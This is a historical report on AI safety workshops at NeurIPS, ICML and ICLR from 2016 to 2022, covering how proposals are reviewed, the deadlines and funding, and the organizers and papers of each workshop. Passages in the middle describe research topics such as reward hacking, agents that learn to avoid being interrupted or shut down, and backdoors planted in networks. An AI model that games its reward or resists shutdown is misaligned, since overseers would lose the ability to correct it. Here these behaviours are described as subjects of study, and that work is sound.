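# Safety workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019

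## What a conference workshop is and how it gets approved

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three largest conferences on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The names stand for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, the International Conference on Machine Learning and the International Conference on Learning Representations. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals, so a paper at one of the three helps a career about as much as an article in a leading journal does in other sciences. ICLR is the youngest of the three. Its April 2026 meeting in Rio de Janeiro was the fourteenth, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ICLR 2026*, while ICML held its 43rd that July.

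Each conference lasts several days and ends with workshops. ICML 2026 scheduled tutorials for 6 July, the main conference for 7 to 9 July, and workshops for 10 and 11 July. A workshop is a half-day or full-day meeting on one topic. Volunteers submit a proposal to the conference and, if it is accepted, run the workshop and choose its speakers and papers. Workshops are fairly new at ICLR. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, counts 2026 as their eighth year, which makes 2019 the first.

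Workshop papers face much less scrutiny than main conference papers. The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) sets a nine-page limit for the main text and calls for double-blind review, a period for authors to respond to reviews, and publication of the reviews of accepted papers. ICML's 2026 call for papers asks for "original and rigorous research" with reproducible experiments or sound theory behind every claim, and ICML publishes accepted papers in formal proceedings. *Your NeurIPS Workshop was Accepted*, a guide for workshop organizers by Rowan McAllister and Yarin Gal that uses 2023 dates as its example, puts the usual acceptance rate for workshop papers at 50 to 90 percent. It suggests that organizers overlook weak experiments if the idea is new and on topic.

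That lower bar is one reason why a young research area may get a workshop before it has a place in the main program. Another is that main-conference review depends on having reviewers who know the subject and earlier work to compare a paper with, and a subject with a few dozen papers is short of both. A workshop needs a handful of organizers and a proposal of a few pages. The conferences also look for new subjects when they choose workshops. In its 2024 call for workshops, ICML asked for topics that focused more than the main conference on new ideas, open problems and interdisciplinary work, and it listed "emerging topic" among its criteria.

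By 2026 the main conference programs included safety. ICML's call for papers lists it under "trustworthy machine learning", with fairness, privacy and robustness, and ICLR's subject areas include "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". For workshops, the same growth has become a disadvantage. In the call for workshops, the 2026 ICML workshop chairs gave "AI Safety" as an example of a topic too general to make a proposal stand out, and "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts" as a better one.

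### The proposal

A workshop starts with a few organizers and a scope. In *Workshop organization guide*, McAllister recommends recruiting co-organizers from different institutions and subfields, and choosing either a family of methods or an application as the scope. He thinks a workshop restricted to both would be too narrow to draw a crowd, and one with too broad a scope would differ little from the conference itself.

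The team then writes a workshop proposal, the short document in which organizers ask a conference for a place. NeurIPS has for years allowed up to three pages on the workshop and up to two on the people involved, with unlimited references. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022*, by Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, required the topic, the invited speakers (with a mark for those who had already agreed), an estimate of attendance and an account of the efforts to make the team and the speakers diverse. Organizers of a workshop that had taken place before also had to report how many papers it had received and accepted, and how many people had attended. The two pages on people include a list of reviewers for the workshop's own papers.

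The criteria changed little between 2022 and 2025. Sedghi and colleagues put an important and topical problem first, followed by diversity, room for discussion, the quality of the speakers, the team's experience, and what would make the workshop "enticingly different" from the hundreds that NeurIPS had already hosted. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023* (Lin, Lourentzou et al.) and *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou) kept nearly all of these criteria. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci et al.) adds a heading called "Why now?", under which organizers should explain what the field risks, such as fragmentation, if the workshop does not happen that year.

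The chairs complained that some past proposals listed a dozen or more speakers, which left no time for discussion, or listed celebrities with no clear link to the topic. They found many proposals too broad and only a few too narrow. They also thought some organizing committees were remarkably large, and a hard limit on committee size followed in 2026.

Some groups have wanted to run safety workshops every year, so the rules on workshop series affect them directly. A series is a workshop that returns under the same or a clearly continued name. NeurIPS neither favors nor penalizes series. It judges each year's proposal afresh, and the chairs expect some new organizers. ICML's 2026 chairs told applicants that a workshop being held for the first or second time has a better chance than a long-running one, because they want to give new groups a turn. A gap in a series, or a new title for much the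 same meeting, therefore does not necessarily mean that interest had dropped.

The other rule covers overlapping proposals. For NeurIPS 2022, Sedghi and colleagues' rule was to choose only one when several strong proposals were on similar topics. From 2023, the NeurIPS chairs wrote that they might accept one or two. ICLR's chairs still accepted only one in 2026. Under these rules, two good proposals for a general safety workshop would have competed for one place at NeurIPS in 2022, but both could have been accepted a year later.

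### Who decides

At NeurIPS, the workshop chairs, a small team that changes from year to year, appoint reviewers to assess each proposal in writing. The chairs read the reviews and decide together "via consensus and judgment" rather than by adding up scores. For the 2023 workshops, NeurIPS recruited 127 reviewers and got at least three reviews of every proposal. For 2026, each proposal had at least two reviewers, and the chairs also aimed for a balance among research areas, applications and theory, according to NeurIPS's announcement of the results.

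Conflict-of-interest rules limit favoritism. Chairs and reviewers take no part in decisions on proposals from their own organization, which for a large company includes all its staff worldwide. Reviewers may not accept invitations to speak at workshops they reviewed. Organizers may introduce their own workshop or moderate a panel, but may not give a talk there.

ICLR follows much the same procedure, and Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that the number of rooms at the venue limits how many workshops it can accept. In 2026, ICML's two workshop chairs instead drew up a shortlist and then the final list alone, without outside reviewers, to keep decisions consistent (ICML, 2026). At all three conferences, a few people put together a program with limited space, so a rejection in one year is weak evidence of what the wider field thought of a topic.

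### From the call for papers to the day itself

Once the chairs approve a workshop, its organizers put up a website and publish a call for papers, which states the topics they want, the format and the deadline. NeurIPS suggests a paper deadline but lets organizers choose their own. It sets a final date for telling authors whether their papers are accepted, and does not extend it. A workshop that misses this date loses its free tickets, and if the organizers also stop responding, the chairs may cancel it. The 2024 dates come from *NeurIPS 2024 Call for Post-Conference Workshops*, by Han, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues, and the dates for other years come from each year's guidance.

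| NeurIPS | Proposals due | Chairs' decision | Suggested paper deadline | Last day to notify authors | First workshop day | Workshop chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 June | 3 July | 22 September | 20 October | 2 December | Sedghi and colleagues |
| 2023 | 31 May | 5 July | 29 September | 27 October | 15 December | Lin and colleagues |
| 2024 | 7 June | 12 July | 30 August | 30 September | 14 December | Han and colleagues |
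| 2025 | 30 May | 4 July | 22 August | 22 September | 6 December | Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues |
| 2026 | 6 June | 11 July | 29 August | 29 September | 11 December | Zamzmi and colleagues |

Since 2024, organizers who keep to the suggested date have had seven weeks to collect papers, down from about twelve in 2022 and 2023. Authors now hear decisions more than ten weeks before the workshop, compared with about six in 2022, and McAllister and Gal point out that many of them need the time to get a visa. ICML's common date for decisions in 2026 was 15 May, but at least one workshop seems to have set a later date. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop about its workshop on the inner computations of neural networks, gave 12 June as the date for decisions, four weeks after the common date.

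A workshop is *non-archival* when its accepted papers do not count as formally published. An author can present work there, get comments, and later submit it to a conference or journal as new. *Dual submission* means sending the same work to two venues at once. Conferences usually forbid it, because two sets of reviewers would review a paper that only one venue can publish. Workshops are the common exception. The NeurIPS handbook permits dual submission to non-archival workshops, and ICML's call for papers exempts work presented at workshops without published proceedings. An author whose paper is still under review at NeurIPS in August can therefore submit it to a workshop that month, if the workshop's call allows it.

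NeurIPS does not want its workshops to repeat finished work, and papers accepted to the main conference should not be presented at them, even in invited talks. McAllister and Gal recommend allowing four-page papers, since some computer vision conferences treat a longer peer-reviewed workshop paper as a prior publication. Under their 2023 guide, organizers could still set up their own proceedings, but Zamzmi and colleagues later declared all NeurIPS workshop papers non-archival.

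The chairs ask for three reviews per workshop paper and no more than three papers per reviewer, in the same words in their 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026 guidance. A workshop therefore needs at least as many reviewers as submissions. Workshops are less strict in practice. McAllister and Gal describe reviewing as optional and know of workshops that check only for fit and correctness. When organizers do aim for three reviews, most papers get two or three and a few get one or none, so the guide advises keeping emergency reviewers on call.

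They suggest accepting a paper if all three reviewers want it and rejecting it if none do. If two want it, the organizers should probably accept it after looking at the dissenting review. If only one does, the organizers should read everything and decide for themselves. They also warn about reviewers who judge in "conference mode", and they advise organizers to disregard a rejection based only on unimpressive results. They recommend setting the paper deadline after the main conference has sent out its rejections, so that rejected papers can be submitted to the workshop. With rules like these, the number of papers at a workshop is a fair measure of how many people were working on a subject and wanted to meet, but not of how good the work was.

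A workshop day lasts seven to nine hours. Invited speakers give the longer talks, a few selected papers get short talks, and most of the others are presented as posters, with an author there to explain the work to visitors. McAllister and Gal recommend at least two hours for posters and at least 45 minutes for a panel discussion. In 2022, with the pandemic still a concern, NeurIPS also set aside a separate day, 9 December, for virtual workshops. Since 2023 it has held its workshops in person only.

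### Who pays

The conference provides a room, technical support and some free registrations, but it does not pay for travel. *NeurIPS 2022 Call for Post-Conference Workshops*, by Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, states that "NeurIPS does not provide travel funding for workshop organizers or speakers", and the same sentence appears in the 2024 call and in NeurIPS's 2025 call. In all three, the chairs add that some workshops have found outside money to bring in speakers. In 2022, an in-person NeurIPS workshop could name six people per day for free registration. ICML does not pay for speakers' travel either. It gives each workshop five free registrations, and organizers pay for extra microphones, furniture and catering.

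NeurIPS does not handle sponsorship for workshops, so organizers who want to offer prizes or travel grants have to find a funder themselves. McAllister and Gal caution that organizers generally cannot keep a sponsor's money in a personal bank account. Organizers can instead ask a university to hold it for a fee, or ask the sponsor to pay the recipients directly. McAllister and Gal also doubt the value of best-paper prizes, which well-funded laboratories often win, and would rather spend the money on travel for students who need it.

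### What counts as a safety workshop

Three research communities attend these meetings. Alignment researchers try to get an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Robustness and security researchers study whether a system keeps working on unusual inputs or under deliberate attack. The third community, FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), studies how computing systems treat the people they affect and who is responsible for the harm. "Trustworthy machine learning" covers much of the second and third areas, plus privacy and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its output). These fields overlap, and ICLR had a workshop in 2026 on algorithmic fairness in alignment procedures.

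This report counts a workshop as a safety workshop if its title or call for papers names safety, alignment, trustworthiness or social responsibility as its main subject. Among the workshops that NeurIPS accepted for 2026, "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond" qualifies by its title. "Interpretability as a Science" would qualify only if its call for papers made safety the main subject, even though many safety researchers work on interpretability. This definition misses safety research described in other terms, and it includes some workshops that few alignment researchers would consider part of their field, such as one on secure and trustworthy quantum machine learning. But anyone who has the titles and calls can check the count.

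## Safe Machine Learning at ICLR 2019 and its forerunners

ICLR hosted the Safe Machine Learning workshop in May 2019, three years after researchers began running workshops on the safety of machine learning at ICML and NeurIPS. The earliest of those workshops had "reliable" in their titles instead of "safe", and some of their wording reappeared in the ICLR call for papers.

### Forerunners, 2016 to 2018

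Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild first met at ICML in New York in June 2016. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that worked well in the past will keep working on new inputs, or on inputs designed to make it fail. He gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples of where this matters. He wanted papers on robustness, adaptation to a changed environment, and monitoring, by which he meant tools that let people judge whether a large system still performs well and intervene if it does not. Most of these topics are ordinary engineering, but two of the six organizers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the long-term dangers of advanced AI.

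| Workshop | Conference | Date | Organizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | ICML, New York | 23 June 2016 | Jacob Steinhardt, Tom Dietterich, Percy Liang, Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor, Adrian Weller |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | NIPS, Barcelona | 9 December 2016 | Jacob Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Adrian Weller, David Duvenaud, Percy Liang |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | ICML, Sydney | 11 August 2017 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt, Adrian Weller, Smitha Milli |
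| Aligned Artificial Intelligence | NIPS, Long Beach | 9 December 2017 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt, David Duvenaud, David Krueger, Anca Dragan |

NeurIPS was abbreviated NIPS until 2018. Steinhardt helped organize all four workshops, and Weller all three editions of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) confirms the date and organizers of the Sydney workshop.

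Steinhardt's second call of 2016, for the Barcelona workshop, added the topic of value learning, the problem of getting a system to learn what people want when their wishes are too complex to write down. The abstract on the conference site, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, lists only robustness, awareness, adaptation and monitoring. Similarly, for Sydney, the abstract in ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* covers robustness, awareness and adaptation, while the call that Weller mailed out for ICML (2017) starts from those three topics and also invites papers on value alignment and on reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the designer did not intend. The organizers may have thought that reliability would appeal to more people at the conference than alignment would, or they may have written the abstracts first and thought of more topics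 later.

The Barcelona workshop had three sponsors: the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. According to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the workshop had 29 papers. CSER backed such workshops because they "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers a place to publish.

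A year later, much the same group, including Hadfield-Menell and Steinhardt, organized a workshop called *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. They named three challenges: learning rewards that reflect human preferences, engineering reliable systems, and dealing with the limited knowledge and imperfect reasoning of both AI systems and their users. The earlier workshops had dealt only with the second of these, reliability. Paul Christiano spoke on learning from human feedback and Jan Leike on learning reward functions, and the day ended with an informal discussion of open problems in alignment.

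Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who later co-organized the ICLR workshop, was in the audience. In *Deep Safety* (2017), a report published by the Future of Life Institute, she called Aligned Artificial Intelligence a "more long-term-focused version" of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Here, *near-term safety* concerns problems that existing systems have, such as bias or weak security, and *long-term safety* concerns what much more capable systems might do. Her impression of the conference as a whole was that near-term safety had become mainstream and long-term safety was slowly becoming so.

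One of her two favorite talks at the workshop was Ian Goodfellow's, which connected near-term and long-term concerns about *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. An attacker could use them to fool a self-driving car. Goodfellow argued that they also matter for alignment, because an advanced system that tries to maximize a reward function could seek out inputs that the function wrongly scores as excellent. Making the system cautious whenever it is uncertain would not be enough, since an adversarial example can make a model extremely confident in a wrong answer.

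In the other talk, Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions with contracts. Nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency, and the parties have reasons to exploit the gaps. Krakovna found the comparison promising but thought the AI problem looked harder, since people who draft a contract share some common sense that artificial agents so far lack.

The day before, on 8 December 2017, a different team of Tosi, Vellido and Álvarez had run the NIPS workshop *Transparent and interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments*. It dealt only with near-term safety and started from applications, mainly healthcare, autonomous systems, and liability in data-driven industries. The organizers asked how to make models more comprehensible and how to involve experts from the relevant field.

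ICML held an engineering workshop jointly with two other AI conferences, IJCAI and AAMAS, in Stockholm in July 2018. ICML's *DISE1* (2018) gives its subject as deep learning for safety-critical applications in engineering. NeurIPS had a workshop that year on the ethics and governance of AI, whose topics included how companies were responding to the European Union's data protection law. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI* presents it as a complement to a separate proposal on fairness, transparency and accountability. The organizers hoped the conference would accept both, because they saw more than two days' worth of material.

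### Specification, robustness and assurance

Before 2019, ICLR put its workshop papers in a single track. In ICLR's *Call for Workshop Proposals* (2018), the chairs announced workshops on separate topics for 2019 and asked for new ones in particular, with proposals due by 28 October 2018. Their examples included interpretability, fairness, governance and uncertainty. The list was open-ended but did not include safety as such.

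A month before that deadline, DeepMind started a blog on safety research. Krakovna, under her forum name Vika, announced it on 27 September in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. In the first post, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. They expected their views to change but felt that the three areas were broad enough to classify current and future research. The organizers of the ICLR workshop used the three areas in the workshop's full title, "Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance". CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, later used the same categories to introduce AI safety.

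*Specification* means defining the purpose of the system. It fails when the objective that designers give a system differs from what they want. The organizers of ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* listed reward hacking, side effects and fairness under this heading. On side effects, they asked how to give an agent an incentive to avoid unnecessary disruption to its surroundings while it pursues its objective. For example, a cleaning robot might break a vase because nobody gave it a reason not to. The organizers also asked whether a solution could carry over to other tasks without creating bad incentives of its own.

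On fairness, the organizers were thinking of systems for hiring, lending and criminal risk assessment, and of the prejudices in the data that such systems learn from. The topic fits with the others because a program that learns to imitate biased hiring decisions is doing what its training rewarded. The fault lies in the objective, as it does in reward hacking.

*Robustness* means designing a system to withstand disturbances. In the call, the organizers asked how to train systems "which never perform extremely poorly, even in the worst case". They also listed adaptation, verification and safe exploration. Verification means checking, ideally by proof, that a system has some property, for example that no small change to an image will alter the label a classifier gives it. Safe exploration means avoiding catastrophic mistakes while a system is still learning by trial and error.

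The ICLR organizers described the adaptation topic in nearly the same sentence as Steinhardt's Barcelona call, which had asked how systems can detect and adapt to changes in their environment. They also kept his example, "low overlap between train and test distributions". Another sentence followed the form of one in the 2017 Sydney abstract, which aimed to bring together researchers from diverse areas "to further the field of reliability in machine learning". The ICLR organizers changed "reliability" to "safety" and added value alignment and fairness to the areas. Weller was on both the Sydney and ICLR teams, which probably explains the similarity.

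*Assurance* means monitoring, understanding and controlling what a system does, before and during its use. Its topics were interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility. An agent that gets less reward when a human supervisor interrupts it may learn to avoid interruptions, so the organizers asked how to ensure that a system behaves safely even when it might be shut down. Privacy means that a trained model should not leak sensitive facts about the people in its training data. It fits the definition of assurance less well than the other three topics.

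Each heading therefore covered both near-term and long-term research. When the workshop met, lenders and courts were already using models, while agents that avoid being switched off were mostly a problem for theory and toy experiments. The organizers wanted to bring near-term and long-term researchers together to explore where their approaches overlap, to make people at ICLR more aware that a positive impact "does not come for free", and to give concerned researchers a place to discuss what their work means for society. The reason for treating the two kinds of problem together was that many existing faults should get worse as systems improve, since a more capable system will find cleverer ways to optimize for the wrong objective.

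### The workshop on 6 May 2019

ICLR's *SafeML2019* (2019) lists eight organizers. Krakovna, Silvia Chiappa, Jonathan Uesato and Ray Jiang worked at DeepMind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Weller were at the University of Cambridge, and Weller also belonged to the Alan Turing Institute. Andrew Trask was at the University of Oxford and Christina Heinze-Deml at ETH Zürich. A program committee of more than 40 people reviewed the papers. Its members included Christiano and Leike, who had both spoken at Aligned Artificial Intelligence, and Solon Barocas, known for his work on fairness.

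The workshop ran from 9:50 to 18:20 at the convention center in New Orleans. Krakovna (2019) reports in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that around 100 people came, which she considered a good turnout. Each of the three areas had one invited talk and one talk presenting an accepted paper.

On specification, Hadfield-Menell spoke about formally stating the value alignment problem. He used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants by watching what they do. David Krueger, who had co-organized Aligned Artificial Intelligence, then presented a paper on learning systems that have an incentive to change the task they face. Its example is a household robot that must predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could make the prediction easier by waking the owner early in the morning.

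Most research on adversarial examples assumed that an attacker could change an input only very slightly. Goodfellow, the invited speaker on robustness, urged researchers to study other kinds of attack and to develop defenses that change over time. Avraham Ruderman showed how searching for the worst case can reveal surprising failures, such as an agent that cannot find the goal in a simple maze.

Cynthia Rudin gave the assurance talk. She argued that a model need not lose accuracy to be interpretable, especially in practical applications, and that interpretability helps with research problems in every area of safety. In the contributed talk on assurance, Beomsu Kim offered an explanation for why training a network on adversarial examples also makes its gradients easier to interpret. (Gradients here indicate how much each part of an input affects the output.)

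The organizers held a separate panel on the question of overlap, with Rudin, Hadfield-Menell, Catherine Olsson of Google Brain and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard. According to Krakovna, its main conclusion was that progress on interpretability helps with all safety problems. The panel also discussed a version of Goodfellow's 2017 argument that a system which games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for its reward function. The discussion included a warning that although near-term and long-term problems often resemble each other, a solution to a near-term problem may be too specific to help with alignment. This is a serious reservation about the workshop's premise, because the two groups gain little from sharing problems if each still needs its own solutions.

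In the afternoon, Goodfellow, Jiang and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah discussed research priorities. This panel recommended more realistic assumptions about attackers, more work on cybersecurity, and a greater say for social scientists in how researchers define fairness mathematically. It also called for complex environments for testing value alignment, such as a *Minecraft* task in which an agent has to build something new without touching existing structures.

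### The papers

The workshop accepted 35 papers, and Krakovna sorted them by subject.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

The call for papers had given specification, robustness and assurance equal standing, but at least 22 of the 35 papers dealt with robustness, counting safe reinforcement learning and verification as the call did. Krakovna attributed the imbalance to the submissions, where half of the papers on near-term safety were about adversarial examples. Three papers dealt with fairness or privacy. Fairness researchers had their own meetings by then, so the call's invitation may not have given them much reason to attend this workshop.

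Krueger's paper on hidden incentives was the only one of the five long-term papers to get a talk. Ryan Carey tested *quantilization*, a method in which an agent picks at random from among its better options instead of always taking the one with the highest expected reward, because an option that looks far better than the others may exploit an error in the reward. Carey altered several standard test environments, including a pinball game, so that the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. A quantilizing agent avoided gaming the visible reward and earned more true reward than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent or one that imitated demonstrations.

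Two papers were about avoiding disaster while learning. Vanessa Kosoy described an algorithm that hands some decisions to an outside advisor to avoid traps, which are states from which the agent could never recover its losses. Zac Kenton and co-authors trained agents in a few small grid worlds and measured how often they ran into catastrophes in new ones. Combining several models helped, as did a separate classifier that blocked dangerous actions, but the two methods made different trade-offs between safety and performance.

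In the last of the five, a policy paper, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license and oversee a market of private regulators and require AI developers to buy regulation from one of them. They thought this could keep pace with the technology and work across borders better than direct regulation. The organizers accepted the paper even though it fell outside the three-part scheme.

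Only five of the 35 papers addressed one half of the workshop's stated purpose. The talks and the first panel did more to address it, because the organizers could choose the speakers and panelists.

### Other safety workshops in 2019

Another ICLR workshop, Debugging Machine Learning Models, took place in New Orleans on the same day, 6 May, at almost the same hours. Its organizers, according to ICLR (2019), were Lakkaraju, Sarah Tan of Cornell, Julius Adebayo of MIT, Steinhardt (by then at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI), D Sculley of Google and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research. They wanted ways to find and correct a model's systematic mistakes before anyone uses it to decide on jobs, bail, parole or loans, and they called such mistakes a safety challenge. Rudin spoke at both workshops. She had the first morning slot at Safe Machine Learning, and at 5:30 pm she told the debugging workshop's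 audience to replace black boxes instead of debugging them. Lakkaraju sat on the first Safe Machine Learning panel and moderated the closing panel at the debugging workshop.

Five weeks later, on 14 June, ICML held two workshops in Long Beach on different aspects of robustness. ICML's *Workshops* (2019) lists Dan Hendrycks, Sharon Yixuan Li, Dietterich, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Justin Gilmer as the organizers of Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning. Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, also had a paper at Safe Machine Learning and later helped draw up a four-part scheme for ML safety. The workshop dealt with how models handle data unlike their training data. For example, a network that can only recognize handwritten digits may confidently label a picture of a cat as a digit. In ICML's *Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning* (2019), the organizers asked for work on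 detecting such inputs, on making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, and on resistance to both accidental and deliberate corruption of the data.

ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* workshop (2019) was for people who study attacks. Nicolas Papernot, Florian Tramèr and eight others, including Liang and Steinhardt, organized it. It listed 33 posters, almost as many as Safe Machine Learning had papers, on subjects such as poisoned training data, stolen models and privacy. The organizers hoped people would agree on a rigorous way to describe attacks on machine learning models. A researcher working on adversarial examples could have taken the same paper to Safe Machine Learning in New Orleans or to this workshop in Long Beach, but the organizers of the two ICML workshops didn't ask participants to consider how such work bears on alignment.

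Safety had a more industrial character at AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, where the SafeAI workshop met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. *SafeAI 2019* (2018) lists as organizers Huascar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They asked safety engineers' questions about how to design trustworthy software architectures, what industry has learned and how to certify a system. But they too wanted to "bridge short-term with long-term issues", and their topics included reward hacking, side effects and the safety of artificial general intelligence.

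CSER counts 22 papers at SafeAI. Sessions covered automated driving, safety requirements, and new approaches to the safety of general AI. A team from IBM Research won the best paper prize for a method of detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a network during training. One keynote speaker came from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Goodfellow was an invited speaker here too, on adversarial robustness for AI safety. Within fourteen months he had presented the subject to alignment researchers at NIPS and safety engineers in Honolulu, and he would speak again in New Orleans.

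SafeAI had a sister workshop, AISafety, at IJCAI in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo helped to organize both, according to CSER's *AISafety workshop at IJCAI 2019*. Unlike Safe Machine Learning, AISafety published formal proceedings, so researchers with finished work on a long-term problem could formally publish it there. For example, dblp (2019), a computer science bibliography, lists an AISafety paper by Krakovna and three co-authors on how to penalize side effects.

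### Whether there was a second edition

Safe Machine Learning appears to have met only once at the three conferences, though that alone says little about demand.

A workshop with nearly the same name was due to meet on 8 June 2020 in Santiago de Compostela, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). ECAI's *SafeML2020* (2020) lists its organizers as Javier García, Moisés Martínez, Nerea Luis and Luis Muñoz, three of them based in Spain and one in London. None of them had organized the ICLR workshop, though Krakovna and Garriga-Alonso were on the ECAI workshop's program committee. The ECAI organizers did not use the three-part scheme or describe their workshop as a continuation. They were interested mainly in the safety and fairness of systems in real use, including the legal side, and listed reward hacking as one of twelve topics.

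## Security and trustworthiness workshops, 2020 to 2022

In the three years after Safe Machine Learning, most of the safety workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR dealt with security, privacy and fairness. Four of these workshops, held in 2021 and 2022 under three different names, shared many of the same organizers. Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, helped organize all four.

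### Towards Trustworthy ML, 2020

A year earlier, ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020) had covered many of the same topics with a different team. Nicolas Papernot and Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain, Florian Tramèr of Stanford, Carmela Troncoso of EPFL and Shibani Santurkar of MIT organized it. Papernot and Tramèr had also helped run the 2019 ICML workshop on security and privacy.

They complained that too much research solved mathematically convenient problems that had little to do with real threats. Their main example was that most research on adversarial examples let the attacker choose only from the *Lp ball*, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of an original input. Someone who wants to get malware past a detector has no reason to stay within that set, so even a perfect defense inside it would leave real systems open to attack.

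The organizers also pointed out that fairness researchers usually assume a model's owner will install a fix when offered one, but some owners have no incentive to do so. The organizers therefore invited methods that treat the owner as the adversary and make the model's decisions fairer from outside, for example by altering its inputs.

They thought the separate fields were studying similar instabilities. Privacy researchers worry about models that memorize their training data, and security researchers worry about models that a small change to the input can fool. The talks ranged from one by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon on adversarial robustness to one by Timnit Gebru on what machine learning researchers could learn from archives about collecting data.

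### Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, 2021

The first workshop with Li on the team was ICLR's *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, held on 7 May 2021. Li organized it with Xinyun Chen and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley, Cihang Xie of UC Santa Cruz, Ding Zhao of Carnegie Mellon, Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland, and Ali Shafahi.

The organizers of the 2021 ICLR workshop wanted to connect security researchers with safety researchers. They described security researchers as looking for the worst attacks on a model and for defenses against them, and safety researchers as looking for constraints that a system must satisfy, such as that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians. The workshop's *Call for Papers* (2021) lists seven topics. Three concern attacks, defenses and the theory behind them. The other four are safety in real-world deployment, formal verification,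 explainable AI, and "Futuristic concerns about AI safety".

Many more security researchers responded. Ten of the 50 titles in the workshop's *Accepted Papers* mention poisoning, backdoors or trojans, which are ways of corrupting a model by tampering with it or its training data. Only two contain the word "safe". Both papers are about reinforcement learning, and Zhao co-authored one, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan.

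The 2021 ICLR workshop gave its best paper award to *Ditto*, by Tian Li and colleagues, which is about federated learning, where many devices train a model together while each keeps its own data. *Ditto* gives each device a personalized model, which is meant to serve unusual users better and limit the damage a corrupted device can do. The runner-up was *RobustBench*, by Francesco Croce and colleagues, a standard benchmark for comparing defenses against adversarial examples.

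### Socially Responsible Machine Learning, 2021 and 2022

Eleven weeks later, on 24 July 2021, four of the seven organizers (Li, Song, Xie and Chen) held the *Workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning* at ICML with six new co-organizers. These were Chaowei Xiao and Mingyan Liu of the University of Michigan; Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and the chip maker Nvidia; Xueru Zhang, who was at Ohio State University by the following year; Jieyu Zhao; and Raquel Urtasun, who had given an invited talk at the ICLR workshop in May.

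ICML's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* workshop (2021) aimed for models that are "fair, robust, private, transparent, and interpretable". Its organizers thought researchers mostly worked on these properties separately and knew little about how the properties affect one another. The call for papers mentioned commercial face recognition products with racial and gender bias, and models for finance and driving that small changes to the input can mislead. It invited papers on fairness, ethics, transparency, interpretability, security and privacy.

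The 25 accepted papers were more varied than those at ICLR. Myra Cheng and co-authors argued that even algorithms designed to be fair can conform to social norms about gender. Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou asked whether people trust advice more when it comes from an AI system. Rakshit Naidu and co-authors estimated the carbon emissions of training with *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that a computation's result would be nearly the same with or without any one person's data.

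The second edition of *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* took place at ICLR on 29 April 2022. It had twelve organizers, six of them new: Kolter, Hongyang Zhang of the University of Waterloo, Yuke Zhu of the University of Texas at Austin and Nvidia, Huan Zhang, Beidi Chen and Xinchen Yan. The organizers repeated most of the ICML text and added a passage on foundation models, which are large models such as GPT-3 that people can adapt to many tasks. They also asked for research on trade-offs between goals and for ways to turn recent theory into practical guidelines.

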